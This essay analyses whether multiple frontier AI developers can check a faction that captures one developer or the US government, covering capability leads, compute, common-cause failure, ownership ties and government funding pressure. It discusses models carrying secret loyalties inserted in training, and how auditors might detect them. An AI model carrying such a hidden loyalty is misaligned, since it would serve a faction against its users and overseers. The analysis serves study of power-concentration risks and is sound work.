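A single project has advantages. Its leaders can set one threshold for stopping and keep to it without falling behind a less careful American company. Hadshar agreed with a commenter that one project might be much easier to stop than many. A board can also refuse permission before anything goes wrong, whereas rival developers mostly react afterwards. These checks could work quite well against a rogue director like the fictional Dr Reeves, if the auditors' tools were good enough to find what he had hidden.

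They offer much less protection against a president, who would nominate the board and whose government the project would answer to. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board as far as possible to technical safety, partly so that it doesn't become too powerful itself, and gives it no say over how the government uses AI strategically. The board would therefore have no authority over a president who used a safe model against his opponents. She says concentration of power is beyond the scope of her work and deserves serious attention. She also thinks the project might absorb many or even most of the companies' employees, which would leave few outsiders able to judge what it was doing.

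Forethought's researchers consider other limits on the project, such as forbidding it to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media, and letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. They object that these limits are only policy. A company that hoards its best model may lose customers to a rival, but a rule against hoarding would have to be enforced on the project after it had become extremely powerful. The objection is fair but slightly overstated, because having several developers is also partly a matter of policy, and a government could merge them. However, the government would have to do so in public and get several sets of owners, managers and engineers to comply, whereas a project might ignore its own auditors without anyone outside finding out.

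In one compromise, the project would do only pre-training and safety testing. A more detailed version, in the comments, bars the project from doing anything else and has more than five companies do the later training and sell the results. This would spread access widely and end the domestic race to train bigger models, but it would not provide the kind of rivals that the premises require. The companies would all be building on the same base model, so a secret loyalty inserted during pre-training might reach all of them, and if the project cut them off, none could train a replacement.

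Who would run the single project, and how well, also matters. In a comment on Forethought's piece, Xavier ORourke argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, debugging and which research to pursue, and that a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might achieve less than a good one. A lone project would probably be worse managed than the best of several competitors. Hadshar tentatively agreed, though she said she might change her mind if pooling the chips gave the project far more computing power. Another commenter thought the likely slowdown mattered most, presumably because it would leave more time for safety research. The reply called this a reasonable position but objected to slowing things down through bureaucracy, which would also make the safety work less competent.

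## Whether rival developers stay close enough to check one another

Rival developers can check a captured one only while their systems are close enough to its own in capability. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close by most public measures, and the lead changes fairly often. But those measures leave out unreleased models, and AI has begun to do some of the research on its successors, which could make a short lead much harder to close.

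### How a short lead could become decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) traces the reasoning of people who expect AI to confer a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that its holder can dominate everyone else militarily and economically. They expect AI systems to do most AI research at some point. How fast a developer improves would then depend on how good its AI is rather than on how many talented people it can hire, so the developer with the best AI would improve fastest and its lead would keep growing. It would then use that lead to design weapons and hacking tools that disable its opponents cheaply.

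Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Aschenbrenner and the writers who quote him mostly had rival countries in mind. A faction inside the United States would need a much smaller lead, because it wouldn't have to overpower China, and if it included the president it would already command the army.

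Months could matter this much even if the follower never falls further behind in time. The research institute Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score rose from 150 in August 2025, for OpenAI's GPT-5, to 174 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year. At that pace, a developer three months behind is about 5 points behind. If AI made research ten times faster for both developers, the follower would still be three months behind, but the gap would be about 48 points, more than the distance between a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and the best model of November 2026. Nobody knows whether scores would rise in proportion, but a three-month lag clearly leaves a larger gap in capability when progress is faster.

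The step from better AI to overwhelming force is less certain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the greatest acceleration in fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. Unlike a hacking tool, which is mostly software, a new missile needs factories and test flights, so rivals might catch up before it was ready. The claim that any gap can only grow also depends on followers being unable to learn from the leader. So far they have learned a good deal, because researchers change jobs and every released model shows competitors what is possible.

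### Who has led, and for how long

GPT-4 had the top score on Epoch's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then held the top score in turn up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days. Epoch counts any increase as a change at the top, even one within the margin of error, so these figures somewhat overstate the turnover.

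They also count models rather than companies, and the company matters more for capture. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and lost it to OpenAI's o1, so the company led for 194 days. Based on scores in the same data, OpenAI also led nearly all the time from December 2025 to June 2026. A company can therefore stay ahead for half a year while the top model changes every seven weeks. OpenAI's margin was sometimes negligible, though, as in June, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

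The race was even closer in the autumn. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174, higher than the trend would have predicted (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. On a separate ranking, the Intelligence Index, that model came second to Fable 5.2 and overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Fable 5.2 scored 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

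A gap of a few points can reflect a real difference in capability. Epoch's latest method estimates the chance that one model is more capable than another, and Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 99 percent chance of beating Claude Fable 5.1, although only three points separated them in October. They give it a 72 percent chance against Opus 5.5, with which it had tied.

An overall score also hides differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics when it came out but scored 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Fable 5.1. Epoch's cybersecurity score is a more useful comparison for a developer that has to defend a government network, and Astra and Opus 5.5 tied on it at 171 in October. Some of those scores are based on only a few tests.

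Outside the top three, the gaps were wider in spring 2026. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 149 in April, slightly less than GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier. Meta's Muse Spark, also from April, scored about the same as an OpenAI model from December. Either company may have caught up since, but in April OpenAI had two close rivals that could have checked it if it had been captured, rather than four.

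Open-weight models limit how far everyone else can fall behind the leading developers. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, up from three in an earlier analysis. Mantell and Stewart report a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot, which a faction in Washington could not order to stop. But those companies have no obligation to keep publishing their weights, and some may stop if a model becomes valuable enough.

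### How developers divide the computing power

Once AI does the research, a developer's chips determine how many AI researchers it can run, so developers with more chips could progress faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip counts for the five largest American developers at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of the five |
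|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

No developer dominated in computing power. OpenAI had less than three times as much as SpaceXAI, and the ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. But OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research in 2025 and the rest to serve customers. A faction in control of the company could roughly double its research effort by reassigning the chips that serve customers, although the company would lose its revenue and customers would notice.

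Few of these developers own their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, and that Google alone holds about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a direct competitor. A rival that supplies a developer's computing power could cut it off, so parity in computing power depends partly on contracts.

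### Whether scale will leave only one

The usual argument that scale will eliminate competitors is that the best model attracts the most customers, their money buys the most chips, and those chips produce the best model of the next generation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) provides some evidence for this. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If the two companies quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, their combined share would rise from 20 percent to about 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five.

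The trend points to two developers, though, rather than one. Anthropic has also caught up from well behind. Its cloud bill was reportedly just over 40 percent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, yet its model topped both rankings in November 2026. In an investor presentation that Amadori and his colleagues also quote, Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Those cycles have barely begun, but so far no company has had the best models throughout.

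Scale also slows the leaders, because once they use most of the world's chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world makes more. Epoch AI calculates that the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to keep quadrupling its computing power. This would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. A slower leader is easier to catch, although by then a follower might struggle to find any chips to rent.

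Scale alone looks more likely to shrink the field to two or three developers than to one. Two developers would be less able to check each other if they shared an investor or rented data centers from the same company.

### What the rankings leave out

Outsiders can rank only the models they can test. Epoch's data include Google's AI Co-Mathematician, which Google has not released, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but without scores for either. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. That delay was short, but Google's staff presumably had the model before the partners did, and outsiders don't know how long before.

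Developers also limit who can use certain capabilities. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that in testing, the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

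Many outside organisations have access to these tools, and more than one developer has built one. But the skills a plotter would most want are the hardest for outsiders to compare, and the rankings may leave out the strongest version of a model.

The wording of one OpenAI document hints at how much could be missing. OpenAI rates its models for the risk that they could speed up AI's own development. In a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model at the High level. That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier.

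Independent evaluators see more, but they can't always publish it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a reasonable commercial motive, but the redactions mean that a competitor or a member of Congress can't work out from the published version how far ahead Anthropic is.

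### AI that does AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its AI agents could complete on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 percent at launching them. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI still regards people as central to the work.

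METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. This persuaded the AI Futures Project's forecasters to bring their dates forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that an AI good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.)

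Others think these forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. The gap widened between June and October. Epoch gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard expected of an employee. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders have the least evidence to examine from the developer that METR thinks has sped up.

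If only Anthropic were moving at double speed, it would gain about a month of ordinary progress on its rivals every month, and the rankings should show this by now. Instead, Anthropic tied with OpenAI in October and led by five points in early November, and OpenAI responded strongly a week later. Bogaart and colleagues call Fable 5.2's score "just one data point" on whether AI is accelerating progress. The simplest explanation is that AI is speeding up several developers at once, which preserves their order but means that each month of lag represents more progress.

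That explanation could fail with little warning. A developer that began to pull ahead of its rivals would see the lead first in its internal models, and outsiders would see it when the developer chose to release one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

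### Ways to limit a lead

Davidson and Hadshar propose requiring a dominant leader to offer cheap access to its near-best models and to sell older weights to rivals. Cheap access would let courts, newspapers and smaller companies use nearly the same AI as the leader, but the leader runs the model on its own computers and can cut them off. Selling weights would protect people better because the leader can't take them back. A rival with the weights could keep using the model, study it for hidden loyalties and train it further.

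The weights for sale would come from models trained with a tenth of the leader's effective computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that computation was growing about 4.5 times a year and that algorithms were becoming about 3 times more efficient each year, which together increase effective computing power about 13.5 times a year. Including improvements made after the first stage of training raises the figure above 30. At these rates, developers gain a factor of ten in roughly eight to eleven months, so the rule would require the leader to sell models about that far out of date.

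The rule would achieve little in 2026, because anyone can already download open-weight models that are about four months behind. It would matter if companies stopped publishing weights or if one developer pulled far ahead of the rest. Unlike a limit set in months, it would also keep the permitted gap in capability roughly constant if research sped up. If AI made research ten times faster, developers would gain a factor of ten in about a month, so the leader would have to sell models about a month old. GPT-4 was about five or six tenfold steps beyond GPT-2, so a gap of one step is substantial but probably not enough to leave a rival helpless.

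The rule would be difficult to enforce because measuring effective computing power requires knowing about the algorithms that developers guard most closely, such as those Anthropic may have had in mind when it redacted METR's evidence. The measurement would also have to include unreleased models, or a leader could hide its best system and sell weights far older than the rule intended. Each sale would create another copy that thieves could steal, and a captured leader might sell weights that already contain a secret loyalty.

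Better information would make any such rule easier to apply. OpenAI argues that developers should have to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up their research, and its own figures show that a company can publish a good deal without revealing its methods. If every developer reported similar figures honestly, a regulator could see one pulling ahead before it released a model. But a faction that had already taken over a developer would have a strong reason to falsify its figures, so the regulator would also need its own inspectors.

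## When separate developers are independent in fact

Even if inspectors correctly find that five developers are equally capable, a faction that controls one of them could face no resistance if the other four rent their computers from that developer.

Two companies are formally independent when they have separate owners and managers. A developer is effectively independent when it can refuse or resist after a faction has captured another developer or the state. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) is about people losing control because of AI, but its definition of control is useful here. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that someone can keep control at one level while losing it at another. By this definition, a developer's directors must be free to refuse, which investors or lenders might prevent, and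 the company must then be able to keep running, which its suppliers might prevent. A company could choose its own products and prices for years and discover only in a crisis that it can't refuse.

Flash.gr's *Keiretsu* compares the AI industry to the Japanese business groups of that name, whose members keep their legal and managerial autonomy but are tied together by shareholdings, bank loans and long-standing trade. It treats the comparison as a loose analogy because the American companies don't form a single group.

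### One cause, several failures

John Downer opens a paper on redundancy in engineering with a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost power in all four engines over the Indian Ocean in June 1982. Four sound engines will almost never fail independently on the same flight, but the aircraft had flown into a cloud of volcanic ash, which choked them all. The crew restarted enough of them to land.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once. In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand separates the root cause, which explains why a part failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why other parts failed with it. On the 747, the root cause was ash, and the coupling factor was that all the engines took in the same air. To find coupling factors, he advises looking for similarities, such as the same design, hardware, software, maintenance staff or location.

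The simplest way to quantify this is the beta-factor model, in which beta is the share of a part's failures that come from a shared cause. In the model, a shared cause makes every part fail at once, and all other failures are independent.

The following example is illustrative, since nobody has measured these numbers for AI developers. Let p be the chance that a faction captures any one developer over some period, and let b be the share of that chance that comes from a cause common to all of them. With n developers, the chance that the faction captures every one is about

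bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

Here bp is the chance that the faction captures all the developers at once through the shared cause, and ((1 − b)p)ⁿ is the chance that it captures each of them separately.

If p is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the chance that the same faction captures every developer is 0.02 + 0.08, or 0.1, with one developer. With two it is 0.02 + 0.0064, or about 0.026. With five it is 0.020, because 0.08⁵ is only about three in a million. Adding developers beyond two therefore helps little, since the shared cause keeps the chance from falling below 0.02. Five developers have a one in 50 chance of all falling to the same faction when a fifth of the risk is shared, compared with one in 100,000 if captures were fully independent.

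NASA engineer Jones (2025) similarly finds, in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, that adding more than two or three identical units of equipment usually gains little, and that common causes typically account for about a tenth of all failures. Once there are a few developers, reducing b helps more than adding another developer. If b were 0.1, two developers would have a 0.018 chance of total capture, slightly lower than the chance for five developers with b at 0.2.

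Engineers often work with small values of b. IEC 61508, a widely used industrial standard, has a checklist of about 40 questions that gives a figure between 0.5 and 10 percent, depending on the equipment. But a faction, unlike volcanic ash, looks for weak points. If one shared cause offered easy control over every developer (the state is the obvious candidate), the faction would try that first, so b could be far higher than 0.2. Engineers can also learn from records of past failures, whereas no faction is known to have captured a frontier developer.

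The model also crudely assumes that a shared cause defeats all the parts or none, though a real one might reach three developers out of five. It treats the parts as alike, but Google and a company that rents its computers are not. Rausand criticises the usual practice of lowering b while holding p fixed, because this raises the rate of separate failures, as if removing a shared weakness made each part more likely to break by itself. That error hardly matters with several developers, since separate captures almost never reach all of them.

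Timing matters more, because a shared cause doesn't have to affect everything at once. Rausand's example is damp air in a room of gas detectors, which makes every detector more likely to fail, but possibly at very different times. Pressure from an investor might similarly act slowly enough for somebody to notice, while a cloud provider could cut off its customers in an afternoon.

The formula also counts only captures. A rival stops being a check if someone shuts it down, bankrupts it or frightens it into silence at the right moment, even if the faction never captures it. Private companies can do that to one another much more easily than they can take one another over.

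### Why more guards may mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards around American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could backfire through common-mode failure, shirking and overcompensation. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces long passages of his argument.

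Common-mode failure is another name for common-cause failure. Sagan's example is worse than the ash case because the backup itself can cause the failure. An additional jet engine can keep an aircraft flying when the others fail, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed, for illustration, that 40 percent of engine failures would do this. Boeing made a similar calculation when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or four. An additional guard at a nuclear site poses the same kind of risk if he works for terrorists.

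Adding engines can't lower the risk of losing them all below the risk from ash, and each added engine raises the risk of a fire that spreads to the others. The equivalent of a fire among AI developers would be a captured company using its hacking tools to break into its rivals, or its coding assistant to plant flaws in the work of rival engineers. Suppose, again for illustration, that each developer has a 0.1 chance of capture and that a fifth of captures spread to all the others. The table compares the chance that a faction captures every developer in this case and in the earlier ones.

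| Developers | All captures separate | A fifth of the risk from a shared cause | A fifth of captures spread to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.026 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.020 | 0.096 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.020 | 0.114 |

If captures can spread like this, two developers are safest, five are hardly safer than one, and six are less safe than one. Davidson similarly suspects that two projects are better than either one or six, although he was thinking mainly about racing.

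The weight to give the last column depends on whether a captured developer could break into well-defended rivals. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought an earlier article in the same journal had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy. He also distinguished failures that one part causes in another from failures with a common external cause. Better computer security would slow a capture that spreads from company to company, but would do nothing to stop capture through a supplier they all depend on.

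Unlike spare engines, guards may relax because each thinks somebody else is watching. Developers could behave the same way. Testing a rival's model for hidden loyalties costs money, and everyone benefits if any one company does it, so each may wait for another to do it. Each would also prefer that another company be first to criticise a vengeful government. Shirking seems less likely when the suspect is a competitor, because exposing a competitor may win over its customers.

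Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, agreed that guards affect one another but questioned how much. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), he points out that Sagan's figures are assumptions and that modest changes to them reverse the result. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then about 84 percent effective, five are 56 percent effective and six are useless. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, five guards reach about 92 percent, and with a multiplier of 0.95 they reach 99 percent. No public data could settle which assumption was right.

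Bunn suggested getting evidence from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already ran, using a more realistic kind of laser tag. Researchers could do something similar for AI by hiding a loyalty in a test model, asking several developers to look for it, and seeing whether each tries less hard when it knows the others are looking.

He also argued that having more guards helps against traitors. With enough guards, a site can require two people to be present for any critical task. If five guards face three attackers and one guard joins the attackers, the defenders are in serious trouble, but twenty guards would probably cope. The number of frontier AI developers in 2026 is much closer to five than to twenty.

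The remaining mechanism, overcompensation, means taking more risks because a backup exists. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launching on an unusually cold morning in 1986. The cold disabled both a rubber ring in the booster and the second ring that backed it up. Engineers had worried that the cold would keep the first ring from sealing in time, and four senior managers at the contractor initially supported postponing the launch. They changed their minds when an official reminded them that there was a second ring.

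A Congress that trusts five developers to check one another might see less need for audits. An army might let one company's AI into every headquarters because it assumes it can switch to another company's, and find out too late that it can't.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested Sagan's mechanisms in a computer simulation in which officials keep hiring guards until security seems adequate. Overcompensation alone didn't make security backfire, but it made it easy for infiltrators to cause that. With infiltrators included, security rose and then fell, because the officials hired more guards without increasing their capacity to vet and supervise them. Shirking made the fall worse. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions and aren't evidence about real guards, but the assumption about supervision applies well to AI. A government that had enough inspectors for two developers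 would have to hire more for six, or the extra four could add more risk than protection.

### Who owns and supplies the developers

Several large technology companies own parts of the developers they compete with. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) describes their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic as hedges on their own AI work, and thinks they avoid controlling positions only because those would raise red flags. In November, Siegler's *Big Tech's Anthropic Bonanza • Jensen's Path Back* cited a Bloomberg report that Amazon and Google would hold about 28 percent of Anthropic's stock after it went public.

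Anthropic's prospectus for the listing describes further ties. *IPO Anthropic обнажило финансовую зависимость технологических гигантов друг от друга* (2026), a Russian article based on Lee Hepner's analysis for the publication BIG, reports that 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in the previous year went through Amazon and Google. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and compete with it. Microsoft is also a long-standing investor in OpenAI. Broadcom, a chip designer, supplies computing resources and helps finance the infrastructure.

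These ties give the companies mixed motives. When Claude does well, Google's shares in Anthropic become more valuable and Google rents out more computers, but its own Gemini models face a stronger competitor. The article suggests that this may weaken price competition, but notes that cross-investment doesn't prove the companies are deliberately avoiding it. A minority stake wouldn't let Google or Amazon force Anthropic to join a plot, but it could make Anthropic's directors slower to accuse a shareholder in public, especially one that handles a large share of the company's sales.

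Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, has invested even more widely. The Straits Times' *Nvidia's web of AI bets* lists stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and a $3 billion purchase of Meta shares announced in October. Google is the only one of the five main American developers not on the list. *Nvidia AI Investments Reach $99 Billion in 2026* (Hart, 2026) puts Nvidia's equity investments in AI companies at about $99 billion in July, up from $7 billion a year earlier. Some headline figures need care, as Flash.gr points out. Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI was a letter of intent, and later reports gave a figure of $30 billion.

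The $3 billion buys a tiny share of Meta, so Nvidia's influence over developers probably comes more from supplying chips than from shareholder votes. When chips are scarce, a supplier can favour some customers over others. But Google designs its own chips, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's as well as Nvidia's, so Nvidia couldn't stop every developer by withholding chips.

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all these chips, whoever designs them. An earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan would be a common cause of failure, delaying every developer's next data centre. But it would be of limited use to an American faction, because its rivals' installed chips would keep working.

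Renting computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, is a more immediate weakness. A faction controlling Google could cut off the machines Anthropic rents from it. This would slow Anthropic badly but not stop it, because Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. Google would damage its investment in Anthropic and could expect a lawsuit, which should deter ordinary managers but perhaps not a faction that expected to be beyond the reach of the courts within weeks.

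Several developers could also fail together without anyone planning it. The International Monetary Fund studied 14 of the largest circular deals, in which AI companies finance their own customers and suppliers, and warned, according to Flash.gr, that these links could amplify a shock if AI revenues disappoint. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion linked to an OpenAI data centre, according to US media. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia's web of AI bets*, Paulo Carvão of the Harvard Kennedy School says spending cuts could hit chipmakers, data-centre builders and their financiers "at once". Shares in several companies that rent out Nvidia chips fell by at least 30 percent in October.

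A crash would probably hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Google or Meta, which have large advertising businesses to support them. The crash itself wouldn't amount to capture, but it could remove two of the strongest rivals at about the same time, or leave them willing to accept almost any terms from a rescuer.

Software and staff also connect the developers. Many engineers program Nvidia chips with the company's CUDA tools, and Nvidia has bought Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and data, for $12.93 billion. If several developers used the same software library, a malicious change to it could reach all of them in one update. If the library is open-source, though, engineers at every company can inspect it.

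Researchers often take methods and habits with them when they change employers, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. The companies may therefore share blind spots, such as trusting a particular test to find a hidden loyalty. But someone who has worked at two companies is also better able to recognise something odd at a former employer, and still has friends there to ask. Rausand's list of similarities includes having the same staff maintain several units, which describes contractors who prepare training data for several developers at once better than employees who move between developers.

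### Making the ties less dangerous

Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, separating the units physically, and avoiding shared control, power and location. Developers can copy some of this. A company could keep enough computing power outside its main cloud provider to run its best model for several months, and insist on contracts that require suppliers to give long notice before withdrawing. A regulator could ask each developer to show that it can move its work within days, just as Bunn wanted nuclear sites to test their defenses against mock attackers.

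Spreading work across several cloud companies costs money, because engineers have to adapt their software to each kind of chip, and idle machines earn nothing. If five developers each spread their work across the same three companies, none depends entirely on one provider, but every provider can interfere with all five. That is still much better than having all five in one company's data centres, since losing a third of its computers would slow a developer but not stop it. It is less clearly better than giving each developer a separate provider, where a captured provider could shut down one developer completely but couldn't affect the other four.

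## Many developers funded by one government

A developer that distrusts one cloud company can rent from another, but it can't switch national governments. Under the ARPA model, the government would also fund the developer. An agency might fund six developers so that nobody can control frontier AI by capturing one of them. If a faction then captured the presidency, all six would have the same funder, which engineers would call a common cause of failure. Having six developers would protect people from the president only if those developers could refuse the government that funds them.

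### What a single buyer can demand

A market with one buyer is a monopsony. Economists mostly study how it lowers prices. To buy a little more, the buyer has to raise the price for everyone, so one more unit costs it w(1 + 1/ε), where w is the price and ε is the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by one percent. The buyer stops when that cost equals v, the value of the unit to it, which gives

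w = v × ε / (1 + ε)

Sellers receive 80 percent of what their work is worth to the buyer if ε is 4, and half if ε is 1. ε is high for sellers who can easily take their work elsewhere and low for those with no other buyer, such as physicists whose only trade is designing warheads. Such physicists will probably put up with unwelcome conditions as well as low pay.

In 2026 the US government is far from being the only buyer of frontier AI. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is less than one percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which had reached $30 billion by spring 2026. But an ARPA-style programme might fund developers that sell nothing to the public, and some products, such as tools for breaking into foreign military networks, have almost no lawful buyers except the US government and its allies.

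Funding more developers can make this worse by weakening each one's bargaining power. A government that funds two developers loses half its programme if it drops one. If it funds twelve, it loses only a twelfth by dropping a troublesome one, and the other eleven will notice what happened.

### How a funder applies pressure

The simplest way for an agency to act against a developer it dislikes is to decline to fund the next phase of work when the current one ends. It can often end the funding sooner, because federal procurement contracts normally let the government terminate them for its own convenience. The company then recovers its costs and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected from the rest.

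An ARPA programme manager can move money between performers without outside reviewers' approval, so the manager can punish a critic and call it a technical decision. For example, the manager can set a milestone slightly beyond a disfavoured performer's reach and then truthfully report that the performer missed it.

Security clearances also give officials control over individuals. An engineer who loses a clearance can't do classified work, even if the contract is still in force. Since the Supreme Court decided *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), judges have generally refused to second-guess an agency's view of who can be trusted with secrets.

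Intellectual property terms determine what a company's refusal would achieve. When the Defense Department pays for all of a piece of software's development, it normally gets unlimited rights, including the right to give the software to another company. When the company shares the cost, the department's rights are narrower, and software developed at private expense stays largely under the company's control. It is less clear how these rules, written for software and technical data, apply to a model's weights. If they do apply, the government could give the model of a company that refused to a company that would comply, and the refusal would hurt the first company without denying the government anything.

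### Companies that don't need the money

A company with a large commercial business can ignore most of this, but it still has to obey the law. Under the Defense Production Act, an executive who wilfully refuses a priority order risks a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer, or, more seriously, up to a year in prison.

Developers that build data centres abroad need export licences for the chips, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action. The government can also charge for a licence. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences.

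Permits work in a similar way, since a data centre can't run without power. In August 2025, for example, the Interior Department ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island that was about 80 percent complete and already had its federal approvals. A judge let construction resume a month later. The federal government has less control over data centres than over offshore wind farms, because state and local authorities issue many of the permits, but it can still delay a project that needs federal land or a connection to the interstate grid.

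These powers are more visible than the funder's means of pressure. A Defense Production Act order names a company, which can then challenge the order in court, but an official who leaves a licence application unanswered for six months or lets a contract lapse may never have to give a reason. A president who wanted to punish a developer quietly would therefore have more ways to do it if the developer also depended on federal money.

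### Los Alamos and Livermore

The United States has funded competing developers of a dangerous technology before, when it paid two laboratories to design nuclear weapons. Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, was the only one until 1952. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, resisted a second laboratory until it gave in to pressure from the physicist Edward Teller and his allies in the Air Force, according to Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*. The Commission put the new laboratory at an old naval air station in Livermore, California, where the University of California already had staff and buildings. The university ran both laboratories, so the rivals had the same contractor as well as the same funder.

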